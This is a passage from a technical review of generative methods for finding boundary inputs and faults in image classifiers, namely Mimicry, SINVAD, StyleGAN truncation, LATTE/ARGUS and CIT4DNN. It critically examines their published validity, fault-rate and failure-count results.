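| Fashion-MNIST | SINVAD | 27.2 | 21.0 | 48.1 | 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepJanus | 26.6 | 20.7 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24.0 | 32.5 | 56.5 | 86.5 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 13.4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 67.3 |
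| SVHN | DeepJanus | 32.8 | 7.8 | 40.5 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47.0 | 8.9 | 55.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 25.5 | 12.0 | 37.5 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 18.8 | 6.4 | 25.2 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 24.3 | 6.4 | 30.7 | 70.7 |

Mimicry's images were clearly the most recognisable on the first four data sets. In the journal abstract, Weißl and colleagues report a validity advantage of up to 36%. This matches the comparison with SINVAD on CIFAR-10, where Mimicry's 80.3% is 36% higher than SINVAD's 58.9% in relative terms, or about 21 percentage points.

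Mimicry's advantage disappears on ImageNet, the data set for which a method without an input model matters most. People named some class in 71.1% of their judgments of Mimicry's images and 70.7% of their judgments of SINVAD's. With ten images and about 20 people, each percentage comes from roughly 200 judgments, so the difference is less than one judgment. SINVAD was ahead on label preservation and boundary preservation. Weißl and colleagues nevertheless write on their project page that Mimicry outperforms both tools "across all benchmarks".

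Even 71.1% overstates how well people could read the ImageNet pictures. Only a quarter of the judgments named either of the two classes the image was supposed to lie between, and at least 46% named some other class. Seven of the ten classes are fish, so someone who sees only a vaguely fish-like shape can choose the wrong species and the image still counts as valid.

Weißl and colleagues attribute SINVAD's lead to the size of the images. At 128 by 128 pixels, a blurred photograph of a hen still looks like a hen, while Mimicry may produce an animal that doesn't exist. This is plausible, but the seeds may also have contributed. SINVAD began with real photographs and Mimicry with generated ones, and a poor seed makes a poor result more likely. Ratings of the unaltered seeds would have shown how much of the damage came from the search. Merabishvili and colleagues later studied truncation, which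 pulls latent vectors towards the average to obtain cleaner images from StyleGAN.

Label preservation is the most important measure for someone looking for faults, and Mimicry leads in it on only two of the five data sets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. DeepJanus leads on MNIST and SVHN. Boundary preservation is a poor substitute, as Mimicry's digits show. People named the seed's digit in 46% of the judgments and the target's in 42%, so the pictures were about as ambiguous to people as to the classifier. Mimicry succeeded in finding the middle between two classes, but it isn't a fault for a classifier to hesitate over a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6.

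The sample is also small. All 20 people were asked about the same ten images per tool, one for each class, so their answers give no information about the other 90. The earlier five-generator study used ratings of 100 images per tool for each of its two digit data sets.

### A second test on ImageNet

In January 2026, Weissl and colleagues tested Mimicry again as a baseline for HyNeA, their diffusion-based generator. All four had also worked on Mimicry. They replaced Mimicry's two objectives with HyNeA's, including the distance term, and limited each search to about 2,700 classifier evaluations. They kept eight of the ten ImageNet classes and replaced tench and ostrich with pizza and teddy bear.

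With these changes, Mimicry caused a misclassification in 82% to 95% of its attempts, depending on the classifier. Its escape ratio was between 0.12 and 0.52, which can't be compared directly with the 0.07 of the first study because the definition had changed. A result now counted as an escape if the classifier's new prediction was outside the original image's top two classes, which is a stricter check on whether the search reached its target. The new ratios suggest that Mimicry often ends up at a different border from the one it targeted.

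People recognized the seed's class in 29% of their judgments of Mimicry's images and 79% of their judgments of HyNeA's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the realism of Mimicry's images at 0.39 and HyNeA's at 0.75. Each figure comes from 20 images. Together with the first survey, these results are fairly consistent evidence that most of Mimicry's ImageNet images no longer show the seed's class.

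The same study also tested Mimicry on a classifier that recognises 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces, such as glasses or a smile. Mimicry changed the intended attribute in just 1% of its attempts. It had no second class whose features it could mix in, because the face generator did not accept a class as input and "no glasses" isn't a category with typical features of its own. Mimicry is therefore best suited to classifiers that choose among several distinct classes.

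### Taking a close pair from the path

Like SINVAD, Mimicry returns a single boundary input rather than a frontier pair. SINVAD minimises the distance from the seed, but neither of Mimicry's original objectives includes that distance, and Weißl and colleagues state that they place no limit on how much the input may change. The result can differ from the seed in shape, texture and background, which makes it hard to tell which change the classifier reacted to.

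Adding a distance term might not be enough to keep the results similar to their seeds. Weissl and colleagues included one in their 2026 test and measured the structural similarity between each result and its seed, with identical images scoring 1. Mimicry's images averaged about 0.2, and HyNeA's averaged between 0.74 and 0.78. Mimicry probably scored lower because its target image is a random example of its class, with its own pose and background. Moving towards the target also adds these features, whether or not they matter to the classifier. Sampling several targets and choosing the one that looks most like the seed could reduce the problem.

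A tester can still find a close pair by repeated halving, as with SINVAD, because the weights define a continuous path from the seed, where every weight is 1, to the result. For example, if Mimicry mixes a 5 with a 6 and its final weights are (0.2, 0.7, 1.0), the first midpoint to try has the weights (0.6, 0.85, 1.0).

If the classifier still labels the result a 5, the tester can cross the boundary by continuing towards the target vector, whose weights are all zero. This works as long as the classifier labels the target image a 6. StyleGAN also adds random noise to its layers to generate fine details, so the tester has to keep that noise fixed. Otherwise two images with the same weights could differ.

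The procedure is a little more reliable with Mimicry than with SINVAD, because Mimicry's generator produced the seed, so the path begins at the exact image that the classifier got right.

Halving the path makes the two images more like each other, but it does not make them more like the seed. Both may still be strange mixtures of a 5 and a 6. The final population contains many other weight lists, so the tester could instead start from the near-tie whose weights are closest to one, since it keeps the most of the seed. A person would then need to check that both images still show a 5.

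## Truncation: pulling latent vectors towards the average

A close pair of images is of little use if both are unrecognisable. StyleGAN has a setting called truncation that makes poor images rarer, and in February 2026 Merabishvili and colleagues measured its effect on boundary testing. All three researchers had worked on Mimicry, and they reused its generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also limited how much a result may differ from its seed, which Mimicry's original search did not do.

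### Better pictures, less variety

Truncation moves a latent vector w part of the way towards the average latent vector w̄:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w)$$

Suppose the average is (0.2, 0.5) and an image has the vector (1.2, −0.5). With ψ = 0.6, the first number becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8 and the second becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.1. A ψ of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a ψ of 0 turns every vector into the average.

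Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) explain in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* that truncation improves the pictures by keeping the generator away from unusual ones. The generator draws these badly because the training data contain few examples of them. When they lowered ψ to 0 in a portrait generator, it produced the same ordinary-looking face every time.

The loss of variety follows from the formula. Subtracting one truncated vector from another cancels the average, so the distance between them is ψ times what it was. Two vectors that were 10 apart are 6 apart at ψ = 0.6. BigGAN's version of truncation, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), redraws random numbers that exceed a threshold, and it also reduces variety. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) likens truncation to guidance in diffusion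 models, which reduces variety too.

For a generator with several classes, the effect of truncation depends on which average the program uses. The StyleGAN2 code in *networks stylegan2* stores a single average for all classes. Dobler, Hübscher and colleagues (2022), in *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs*, found that moving towards such an average gradually removed the requested class from generated paintings. A flower painting lost its flowers, and the average itself was not a convincing painting. They solved this by calculating a separate average for each class. Merabishvili and colleagues describe only one running average, so lowering ψ for a 5 probably makes it more like digits in general rather than a more typical 5.

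### Mixing a seed with a rival class

One of their two algorithms combines truncation with Mimicry's idea of mixing two classes. For a seed that shows a 5, it works as follows:

1. It generates the 5 without truncation and checks that the classifier recognises it with enough confidence and a large enough lead over the runner-up.
2. It lists the rival classes with the highest confidences, such as 6 and 3.
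3. It truncates the seed's latent vector with a chosen ψ and generates the image again.
4. It mixes this vector with a truncated vector for one rival, in selected layers, and searches for the smallest share λ of the rival that changes the classifier's answer.
5. It records the truncated seed and the mixed image as a pair if they are similar enough. Otherwise, it tries the next rival.

The two images must have a structural similarity of at least 0.95 and a pixel distance of at most 0.2. These limits are strict, considering that Mimicry's ImageNet results in the HyNeA study had an average similarity of about 0.2 to their seeds.

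Mimicry evolves a separate weight for every layer. Here all selected layers share one weight, λ, so the possible mixtures lie on a line and the algorithm can use binary search.

### Halving the interval

Binary search is the same repeated halving that can turn a SINVAD or Mimicry result into a frontier pair. Suppose the classifier labels the image at λ = 0 a 5 and the image at λ = 1 a 6. The search might then go as follows:

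| Step | λ tested | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 5 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 5 | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | 6 | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

After n steps, the interval is 1/2<sup>n</sup> wide. If the image changes by a pixel distance of at most M per unit of λ, the images at the two ends are at most M/2<sup>n</sup> apart. With M = 12, this bound is 0.375 after five steps and about 0.012 after ten. A tester can therefore make the two images as close as they want, until the difference is too small to represent in whole-number pixel values.

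The search finds a change of answer, but not necessarily the first one along the line. In the example, the classifier's answer might also be 3 between λ = 0.22 and λ = 0.36, then return to 5 until λ = 0.70. The search tests 0.5, gets the answer 5 and discards everything below it, including the region where the answer is 3. This can happen with real generators because, as Karras and colleagues point out, features absent at both ends of a latent path can appear in the middle. Merabishvili and colleagues describe the result as the smallest λ that changes the answer, but this is guaranteed only if the answer changes just once along the line.

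A tester could reduce this risk by testing λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on before halving. The answer would change between 0.2 and 0.3, and repeatedly halving that interval would find the crossing at 0.22. The tester could still miss a very narrow region between two test points.

Missing the first crossing also makes the similarity limits harder to meet. The algorithm pairs the mixed image with the truncated seed at λ = 0, so once it has located a crossing, further halving cannot bring the two much closer. An image at λ = 0.70 may differ too much from the seed, even if one at 0.22 would have been acceptable. The two ends of the last interval would make a much closer pair, but the recorded pair has the advantage of including the seed itself.

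### Lowering ψ until the answer changes

The other algorithm, called first-flip, uses truncation alone. It generates an image at ψ = 1, skips it if the classifier mislabels it, and otherwise lowers ψ in steps until the label changes. For example, the classifier might output 5 at ψ = 1.0, 0.95 and 0.90, then 3 at 0.85, where the search stops and records the image. First-flip is untargeted and needs no rival class or choice of layers to mix.

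First-flip starts at one end and moves in steps, so it finds the first change to within one step, unless the answer changes and changes back between two steps. The truncated vectors lie on a straight line, so a tester could halve the interval between 0.90 and 0.85 to get a closer pair.

Truncation usually makes pictures more realistic and the classifier more confident, yet it also causes errors. A likely explanation is that different digits are pulled towards the same average. As a 5 moves towards it, the features that distinguish a 5 from other digits may fade. If so, some of the classifier's changed answers will be correct, because the picture now shows a different digit.

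Merabishvili and colleagues show one image that people rejected at ψ = 1 but accepted at ψ = 0.55. The classifier gave the expected answer at ψ = 1 but not at ψ = 0.55. The second result is a fault, but the two images are not a useful frontier pair because the first was not a valid example of its class.

They also tried an adaptive version of the mixing algorithm. If a seed fails the initial confidence check, this version lowers ψ until the seed passes, then uses it for mixing. They expect these seeds to lie near a decision boundary. On MNIST, 12 of the 15 usable results came from such seeds.

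### What people accepted

For each setting, the search ran until it had found 25 images that changed the network's answer. Two people judged whether each image was a valid example of the seed's class, without knowing how it had been made, and settled disagreements by discussion. Their verdicts measure label preservation as well as validity, but telling them the expected class probably made them more lenient than people who had to name the digit themselves.

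The table gives the share of images they accepted and the variety of those images. Variety is the average perceptual distance between pairs of images, calculated with a neural network.

| Setting | MNIST: accepted | Variety | Fashion-MNIST: accepted | Variety | CIFAR-10: accepted | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 44% | 0.194 | 92% | 0.240 | 52% | 0.424 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 96% | 0.236 | 52% | 0.404 |
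| Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 100% | 0.173 | 64% | 0.400 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 100% | 0.203 | 60% | 0.406 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 96% | 0.166 | 68% | 0.383 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 100% | 0.170 | 64% | 0.338 |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 60% | 0.252 | 88% | 0.214 | 52% | 0.421 |
| Truncation alone | 76% | 0.156 | 100% | 0.227 | 64% | 0.386 |

Truncation produced the expected trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At ψ = 0.6, people accepted more of the images than without truncation, but variety was 22% lower on MNIST and 10% lower on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, people accepted nearly all the images even without truncation, so truncation could do little to raise acceptance, and variety still fell.

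Merabishvili and colleagues recommend a ψ of about 0.6, but 25 images are too few to identify the best value. On MNIST, the difference between 80% at 0.6 and 68% at 0.5 is three images. The rise from 44% to 80% is nine images and would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.02 in an exact test). That evidence is weaker than it looks, because 0.6 was the best of several settings. On CIFAR-10, the rise from 52% to 68% is four images and could easily be chance. Even 25 acceptances out of 25 are compatible with a true rate of about 88%.

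The general trend has better support. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 together, people accepted 49 of 100 images with no truncation or a ψ of 0.9, and 70 of 100 with a ψ of 0.6 or 0.5. The settings reused the same seeds, so these images are not fully independent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that truncation helps.

### How many faults each seed gave

The paper defines the fault rate as the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. People saw only images on which the classifier's answer had changed, so every setting should score 100% by that definition, but all 24 published values match the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds tried. For mixing at ψ = 0.6 on MNIST, for example, 20 accepted images from 455 seeds give 4.39%. The figures therefore measure how many accepted images the search produced per seed, not how often the classifier fails.

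| Setting | MNIST: seeds | Fault rate | Fashion-MNIST: seeds | Fault rate | CIFAR-10: seeds | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 504 | 2.18% | 431 | 5.33% | 275 | 4.72% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 518 | 2.31% | 502 | 4.78% | 249 | 5.22% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 461 | 3.47% | 718 | 3.48% | 252 | 6.34% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 549 | 2.55% | 706 | 3.54% | 249 | 6.02% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 4.39% | 392 | 6.12% | 158 | 10.7% |
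| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 3.79% | 526 | 4.75% | 118 | 13.5% |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 161 | 9.31% | 169 | 13.0% | 255 | 5.09% |
| Truncation alone | 499 | 3.80% | 93 | 26.8% | 266 | 6.01% |

The results don't support the general claim Merabishvili and colleagues make in the abstract, that mixing has a higher fault detection rate than truncation alone and also improves validity and variety. On Fashion-MNIST, truncation alone had a fault detection rate of 26.8%, about twice the 13.0% of the best mixing setting. Across the three data sets, it had a higher rate than mixing in 15 of 21 comparisons. No mixing setting beat it on all three of fault rate, acceptance and variety on any data set, although ψ = 0.8 came close on CIFAR-10, where it was better on two and tied on the third. Later in the paper, Merabishvili and colleagues call first-flip the most efficient method for finding faults.

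The best mixing setting found more faults per seed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but fewer on Fashion-MNIST. All three differences are too large to dismiss as chance, so the better method seems to depend on the data set. The adaptive version was the most productive mixing setting on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it isn't a safe default, because on CIFAR-10 it gave 13 accepted images from 255 seeds, while a fixed ψ of 0.5 gave 16 from 118.

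The number of seeds is also an imperfect measure of how much computation each method uses. The adaptive version and first-flip can try several values of ψ on one seed, while each fixed setting uses only one value, though it may test several rivals and many values of λ. Comparing the number of generated images or classifier evaluations would be fairer. It is also unclear what the seed counts include, because the planned 20 seeds per class for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST would give 200 per data set, far fewer than most of the counts in the table.

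The study did not include ImageNet, where Mimicry's images were hardest to recognise. Truncation towards a shared average could make them worse, because an average of sharks, hens and ostriches is unlikely to look like any animal. The class averages that Dobler and colleagues used would be more promising there. They should also make first-flip's results easier to trust, since an image that moves towards the average 5 is less likely to stop being a 5.

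## LATTE: single steps towards examples of other classes

LATTE, which Duan and colleagues released in June 2026, moves a seed's latent vector part of the way towards a real image of another class, decodes the result and checks whether the classifier's prediction has changed. It then returns to the seed and tries another direction. Unlike SINVAD, Mimicry and the benchmark's genetic algorithm, LATTE generates each image without feedback from the classifier's outputs on earlier ones.

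### A codebook of latent vectors

LATTE's generator is a vector-quantised autoencoder, a design that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, roughly one for each region of the picture. The program then compares each vector z with a codebook, a list of vectors e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub> and so on that it has learned during training, and replaces z with the nearest one:

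$$z_q=e_k,\quad k=\arg\min_j\|z-e_j\|$$

The decoder receives only these codes. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 vectors and a codebook of 512 codes. This reduced each photograph from 393,216 bits to 9,216, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Training adds two terms to the usual reconstruction error. The first moves each code towards the encoder outputs it replaces, so that the code summarises a cluster of outputs (*Generative Models*, 2026). The second keeps the encoder's outputs close to their codes. If the encoder gives (1.0, 1.0) and the nearest code is (1.2, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.08. The first term then adds 0.08 to the loss, and the second adds a quarter of that, 0.02, with van den Oord and colleagues' settings.

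The codebook can only partly keep test images plausible, although Duan and colleagues expect it to do so. The decoder was trained on each code, but the combination may never occur in real images, just as a sentence can be nonsense although every word is in the dictionary. To generate new pictures, van den Oord and colleagues trained another network to learn which codes tend to occur together. LATTE has no such network and relies on staying close to a real seed.

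### One step for each anchor

LATTE creates a test image as follows:

1. It encodes a seed, a real image that the classifier labels correctly.
2. It picks another class at random, then a random image of that class, and encodes it too. This image is the anchor.
3. It moves the seed's vectors E tenths of the way towards the anchor's. The default for E is 3.
4. It replaces each of the resulting vectors with the nearest code.
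5. It decodes the codes into a test image.
6. It runs the classifier on the test image and compares the answer with the one for the seed.

Step 3 amounts to

$$z_{\text{test}}=z_{\text{seed}}+\frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}}-z_{\text{seed}})$$

Each step covers a fixed fraction of the distance to the anchor, so a more distant anchor produces a longer step. Mimicry also mixes two images, but it searches for the best proportions with one target, while LATTE uses the same proportion with thousands of anchors.

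Suppose an image has one latent vector with two numbers, and the codebook has four codes: (1.2, 0.8), (2.4, 1.2), (0.6, 3.0) and (4.8, 2.2). The seed is an image of a 5 whose latent vector is (1.0, 1.0). The table shows two tests with E = 3.

| Anchor | Anchor's vector | After the step | Nearest code | Answer for the decoded image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 6 | (5.0, 2.0) | (2.2, 1.3) | (2.4, 1.2) | 6 |
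| A 3 | (0.0, 3.0) | (0.7, 1.6) | (1.2, 0.8) | 5 |

The step towards the 6 changes the answer, and LATTE records a failure. The step towards the 3 is too short to reach another code. It ends at (1.2, 0.8), the code nearest to the seed, so the test image is the same as if the seed had not moved. A real image has many vectors, and a step usually changes the codes of some but not all of them.

### From a changed answer to a pair

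When LATTE tests a single network, each failing input can be paired with its correctly classified seed. As with DLFuzz, the two form a frontier pair if people still see the seed's class in both. SINVAD and Mimicry need extra halving steps to produce such a pair. LATTE's anchor sets only the direction of the step. The search is untargeted, so a step towards a 6 also counts as a failure if the network's prediction changes to 3.

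The pair may not be very close, because LATTE always takes the full step. A tester could halve the step repeatedly, but the codebook limits how close the pair can get. In the example, the nearest code changes from (1.2, 0.8) to (2.4, 1.2) when the seed has moved about 18% of the way towards the 6, and there is no image in between. With a full grid, the closest possible pair would differ in a single code.

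With two networks, LATTE starts from seeds on which both agree and records a failure when they disagree about the test image. The result is a single image, as in DeepXplore. However, because the networks agreed on the seed, at least one of them has changed its answer. For that network, the seed and the test image are again a candidate pair, although someone has to check that its answer for the seed was right.

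### Results with one network

Duan and colleagues tested ten networks, two for each of five data sets. For the single-network oracle, they compared LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each method started from the same 100 correctly classified seeds, and the results are averages over ten runs. "Seeds covered" is the share of seeds with at least one failure. The times exclude training the generators.

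| Network | Method | Failures | Seeds covered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | SINVAD | 322 | 32% | 11.8 |
| | Mimicry | 2,451 | 99% | 38.3 |
| | LATTE | 2,982 | 100% | 8.7 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | SINVAD | 298 | 29% | 11.4 |
| | Mimicry | 2,314 | 99% | 39.4 |
| | LATTE | 2,875 | 100% | 8.4 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | SINVAD | 684 | 43% | 13.5 |
| | Mimicry | 4,287 | 98% | 41.8 |
| | LATTE | 5,513 | 100% | 9.6 |
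| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | SINVAD | 612 | 39% | 13.1 |
| | Mimicry | 4,062 | 98% | 39.2 |
| | LATTE | 4,802 | 100% | 9.1 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | SINVAD | 942 | 44% | 68.4 |
| | Mimicry | 5,614 | 98% | 214.3 |
| | LATTE | 6,137 | 100% | 53.7 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | SINVAD | 815 | 42% | 72.3 |
| | Mimicry | 5,429 | 98% | 198.4 |
| | LATTE | 6,284 | 100% | 51.3 |

LATTE found 9% to 29% more failures than Mimicry in about a quarter of the time. It is fast because no test depends on another, so a graphics card can decode and classify many at once. Its failures were also the most varied, measured by how many different wrong answers each seed led to. This follows largely from the design, since LATTE steps towards every other class, while Mimicry aims at the class the network ranks second.

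The evaluation does not show how much the anchors contribute. A comparison with equally long steps in random directions would show whether moving towards other classes finds more failures than moving away from the seed in any direction.

### What the budget counts

Duan and colleagues describe the budget as 10,000 tests for each of the 100 seeds, or a million in total, but they give the times per 10,000 tests. The failure counts also seem to be per 10,000 tests, which would mean that 29% to 63% of LATTE's tests changed the classifier's answer.

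This budget is awkward for methods designed for long searches. In their study, Weißl and colleagues let Mimicry run the classifier 15,000 times to produce one boundary input. At the speed they reported, 10,000 runs would take about 53 seconds on handwritten digits and 275 seconds on ImageNet, which is close to the times in the table. So the comparison probably counts every image that Mimicry tries during a search as a separate test. If each seed received 10,000 tests, Mimicry had two thirds of its usual budget, which is reasonable. If all 100 seeds shared the 10,000 tests, each search had only 100, which is far too few.

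In either case, neither competing method is designed to maximise the failure count. An image with a confidence of 0.51 in the seed's class and 0.49 in a rival class is an excellent result for Mimicry, but this table does not count it as a failure. SINVAD needs only one changed image per seed. Its low seed coverage is a more serious weakness, although its tendency to stop early, which Weißl and colleagues observed on photographs, may have contributed.

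Mimicry also normally generates its own seeds, because StyleGAN has no encoder for real images. Duan and colleagues do not explain how they gave it the same real seeds as LATTE. If they had to approximate each photograph with StyleGAN first, some of Mimicry's images may already have differed from the original seeds before the search began.

They did check whether LATTE's images lie in uncertain regions, using the entropy of the classifier's confidences on handwritten digits:

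$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

LATTE's images tended to have higher entropy than those of the other methods. But a tie between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a five-way tie has 1.61, so higher entropy does not mean an image is closer to a boundary between two classes. The distance measure from Mimicry's study would have been more informative.

### Numbers shared with an earlier paper

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025) presented LATTE's forerunner, ARGUS, in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*. ARGUS uses the same sequence of encoding, mixing, snapping to codes and decoding. It differs mainly in training, which adds two discriminators trained to distinguish mixed images and latent vectors from the originals, so that the autoencoder learns to make them harder to tell apart.

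With a 30% step, ARGUS changed the answers of the two CIFAR-10 networks in 55.13% and 48.02% of tests, and those of the two ImageNet networks in 61.37% and 62.84%. LATTE's failure counts for the same networks are 5,513, 4,802, 6,137 and 6,284. These counts have the same digits as the ARGUS percentages, although the ARGUS experiments used ten seeds per data set instead of 100 and 50 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000.

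Separate experiments would hardly ever agree so exactly, and the LATTE paper does not explain the match. The LeNet-5 results contain a related discrepancy. The discussion of step size gives more than 4,300 failures at the default setting, close to ARGUS's rate of 43.75%, but the main table gives 2,875, so it is unclear which set-up produced some of LATTE's results. Duan and colleagues have published the code, so a tester can repeat the comparison before relying on these counts.

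### Combinations of latent features and tests with two networks

For the two-network oracle, the main competitor is *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024). It tries to cover the latent space of a variational autoencoder systematically, without using seeds or searching for failures. It divides the range of each latent number into intervals of equal probability and chooses tests so that every combination of intervals for any three latent numbers occurs at least once. If there were only two numbers, one for slant and one for stroke thickness, with ten intervals each, ten tests could include every interval, but covering every pair would take 100. With more latent numbers, each test covers many combinations at once. For handwritten digits, with nine numbers and 20 intervals each, 14,658 tests cover up to 672,000 three-way combinations. CIT4DNN can also restrict its tests to rare inputs,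 whose latent vectors lie unusually far from the centre. On digits, this raised the share of tests on which two networks disagreed from 5% to 20%.

The table shows how often the two networks for each data set disagreed in 10,000 tests.

| Data set | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

All three methods took between 9 and 15 seconds. Ten classes form 45 possible pairs, and LATTE's disagreements involved the widest range of them, even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from each method.

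LATTE's lead on MNIST may be smaller than it looks. In Dola and colleagues' own experiments with the rarest inputs, CIT4DNN's failure rate on MNIST corresponds to 1,957 disagreements per 10,000 tests, compared with 718 in the table. The rates on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN correspond to 2,697 and 2,463, almost the same as in the table. The limit of 10,000 tests also stops CIT4DNN before it has covered all three-way combinations, which takes up to about 18,000 tests on Fashion-MNIST and 30,000 on SVHN. The comparison therefore measures disagreements but not the systematic coverage that Dola and colleagues built the tool to provide.

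LATTE's rate on house numbers is suspiciously high. The two SVHN networks are 96.17% and 95.57% accurate, so they can disagree on at most about 8% of the real test images, yet they disagreed on half of LATTE's images. Many of these images may lie near a boundary, as intended, but others may no longer show a clear digit. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* notes that it is often difficult to keep images meaningful when methods like CIT4DNN alter latent vectors, and the same concern applies to LATTE.

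### Drift and step size

Duan and colleagues measured the semantic drift of LATTE's images, but nobody judged the images for validity or label preservation. The drift measure uses DINOv2, a network that learned to describe images from unlabelled pictures, to turn the seed and the test image into two vectors. The drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Identical images score 0, and a drift of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

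| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| SINVAD | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

LATTE's images stayed closest to their seeds on average. But drift cannot show whether a 5 is still a 5, because closing the lower curve turns it into a 6 while leaving most of the image unchanged. A drift of 0.11 on handwritten digits is hard to interpret without knowing the usual drift between two real 5s and between a 5 and a 6.

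Larger steps produce more failures and more drift. The number of failures begins to level off at E = 3 or 4, while drift keeps rising. On handwritten digits, drift grows from 0.11 at E = 3 to about 0.29 at E = 5. Beyond that, the images increasingly resemble the anchor. The default of 3 is a sensible compromise between failures and drift, but only human ratings could show at which step size people start to see another class.

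Ten students rated how similar each ARGUS image was to its original, but they did not judge what it showed. They gave ARGUS an average above 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 at every step size, while most of the pixel-based tools scored below 2. Adding 1,000 ARGUS images to CIFAR-10's training set raised a network's accuracy from 85.24% to 88.02%, compared with 85.72% for 1,000 extra real images. This is indirect evidence that many of the labels were still right, since images with wrong labels would be less likely to help.

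Duan and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of excessive sensitivity, not proof of an error. Even this cautious reading requires the two images to show the same thing.

### What a zero-length step would show

Some of the changed answers may be due to the autoencoder rather than the anchors. LATTE compares the decoded test image with the original seed, which has never passed through the autoencoder, and encoding, snapping and decoding alter an image even without a step towards an anchor. Kang and colleagues cautioned in their workshop paper that an autoencoder trained on a limited set of images may not represent others well, and in the journal version they measured the loss of accuracy on small photographs. They used a different kind of autoencoder. A vector-quantised one should do less damage, but it has the same problem.

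In the two-dimensional example, the step towards the 3 ended at the seed's own code. If the classifier had classified the decoded image as a 3, LATTE would have recorded a failure even though the step had not changed the code. One poorly reconstructed seed could produce thousands of such failures, because LATTE pairs it with thousands of anchors. If the classifier misclassified the reconstructions of 15 out of 100 seeds, about 1,500 of every 10,000 tests could count as failures for this reason.

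A step of length zero would measure the effect directly, because it would encode and decode each seed without moving it. Any change in the classifier's prediction would then come from the autoencoder alone. Neither paper includes this test, but ARGUS's results for short steps allow a rough estimate. The last column of the table gives the rate at zero, found by extending a straight line through the two measured rates.

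| Network | Answers changed at 10% | At 20% | Estimate at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 23% | 32% | 15% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 21% | 31% | 11% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 29% | 40% | 19% |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 38% | 46% | 30% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 37% | 49% | 24% |

These estimates are rough because the true curve may drop steeply near zero, there were only ten seeds per data set, and the classifier may have misclassified some of those seeds to begin with. Still, moving just a tenth of the way towards another image changed more than a fifth of the predictions on handwritten digits, which both networks normally classify with about 99% accuracy.

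Reconstruction error cannot explain all of LATTE's results, because it alone would produce at most one wrong answer per seed, and LATTE found many different ones. But it could account for a considerable share of the failure counts, and the comparison with other generators depends on how well each one reconstructs its seeds.

A tester could fix this with one extra image per seed, the seed's reconstruction. The tester would discard every seed whose reconstruction changes the classifier's answer, then compare each test image with the reconstruction instead of the original. Both images would then have passed through the same decoder, so any difference between them would come from the step.
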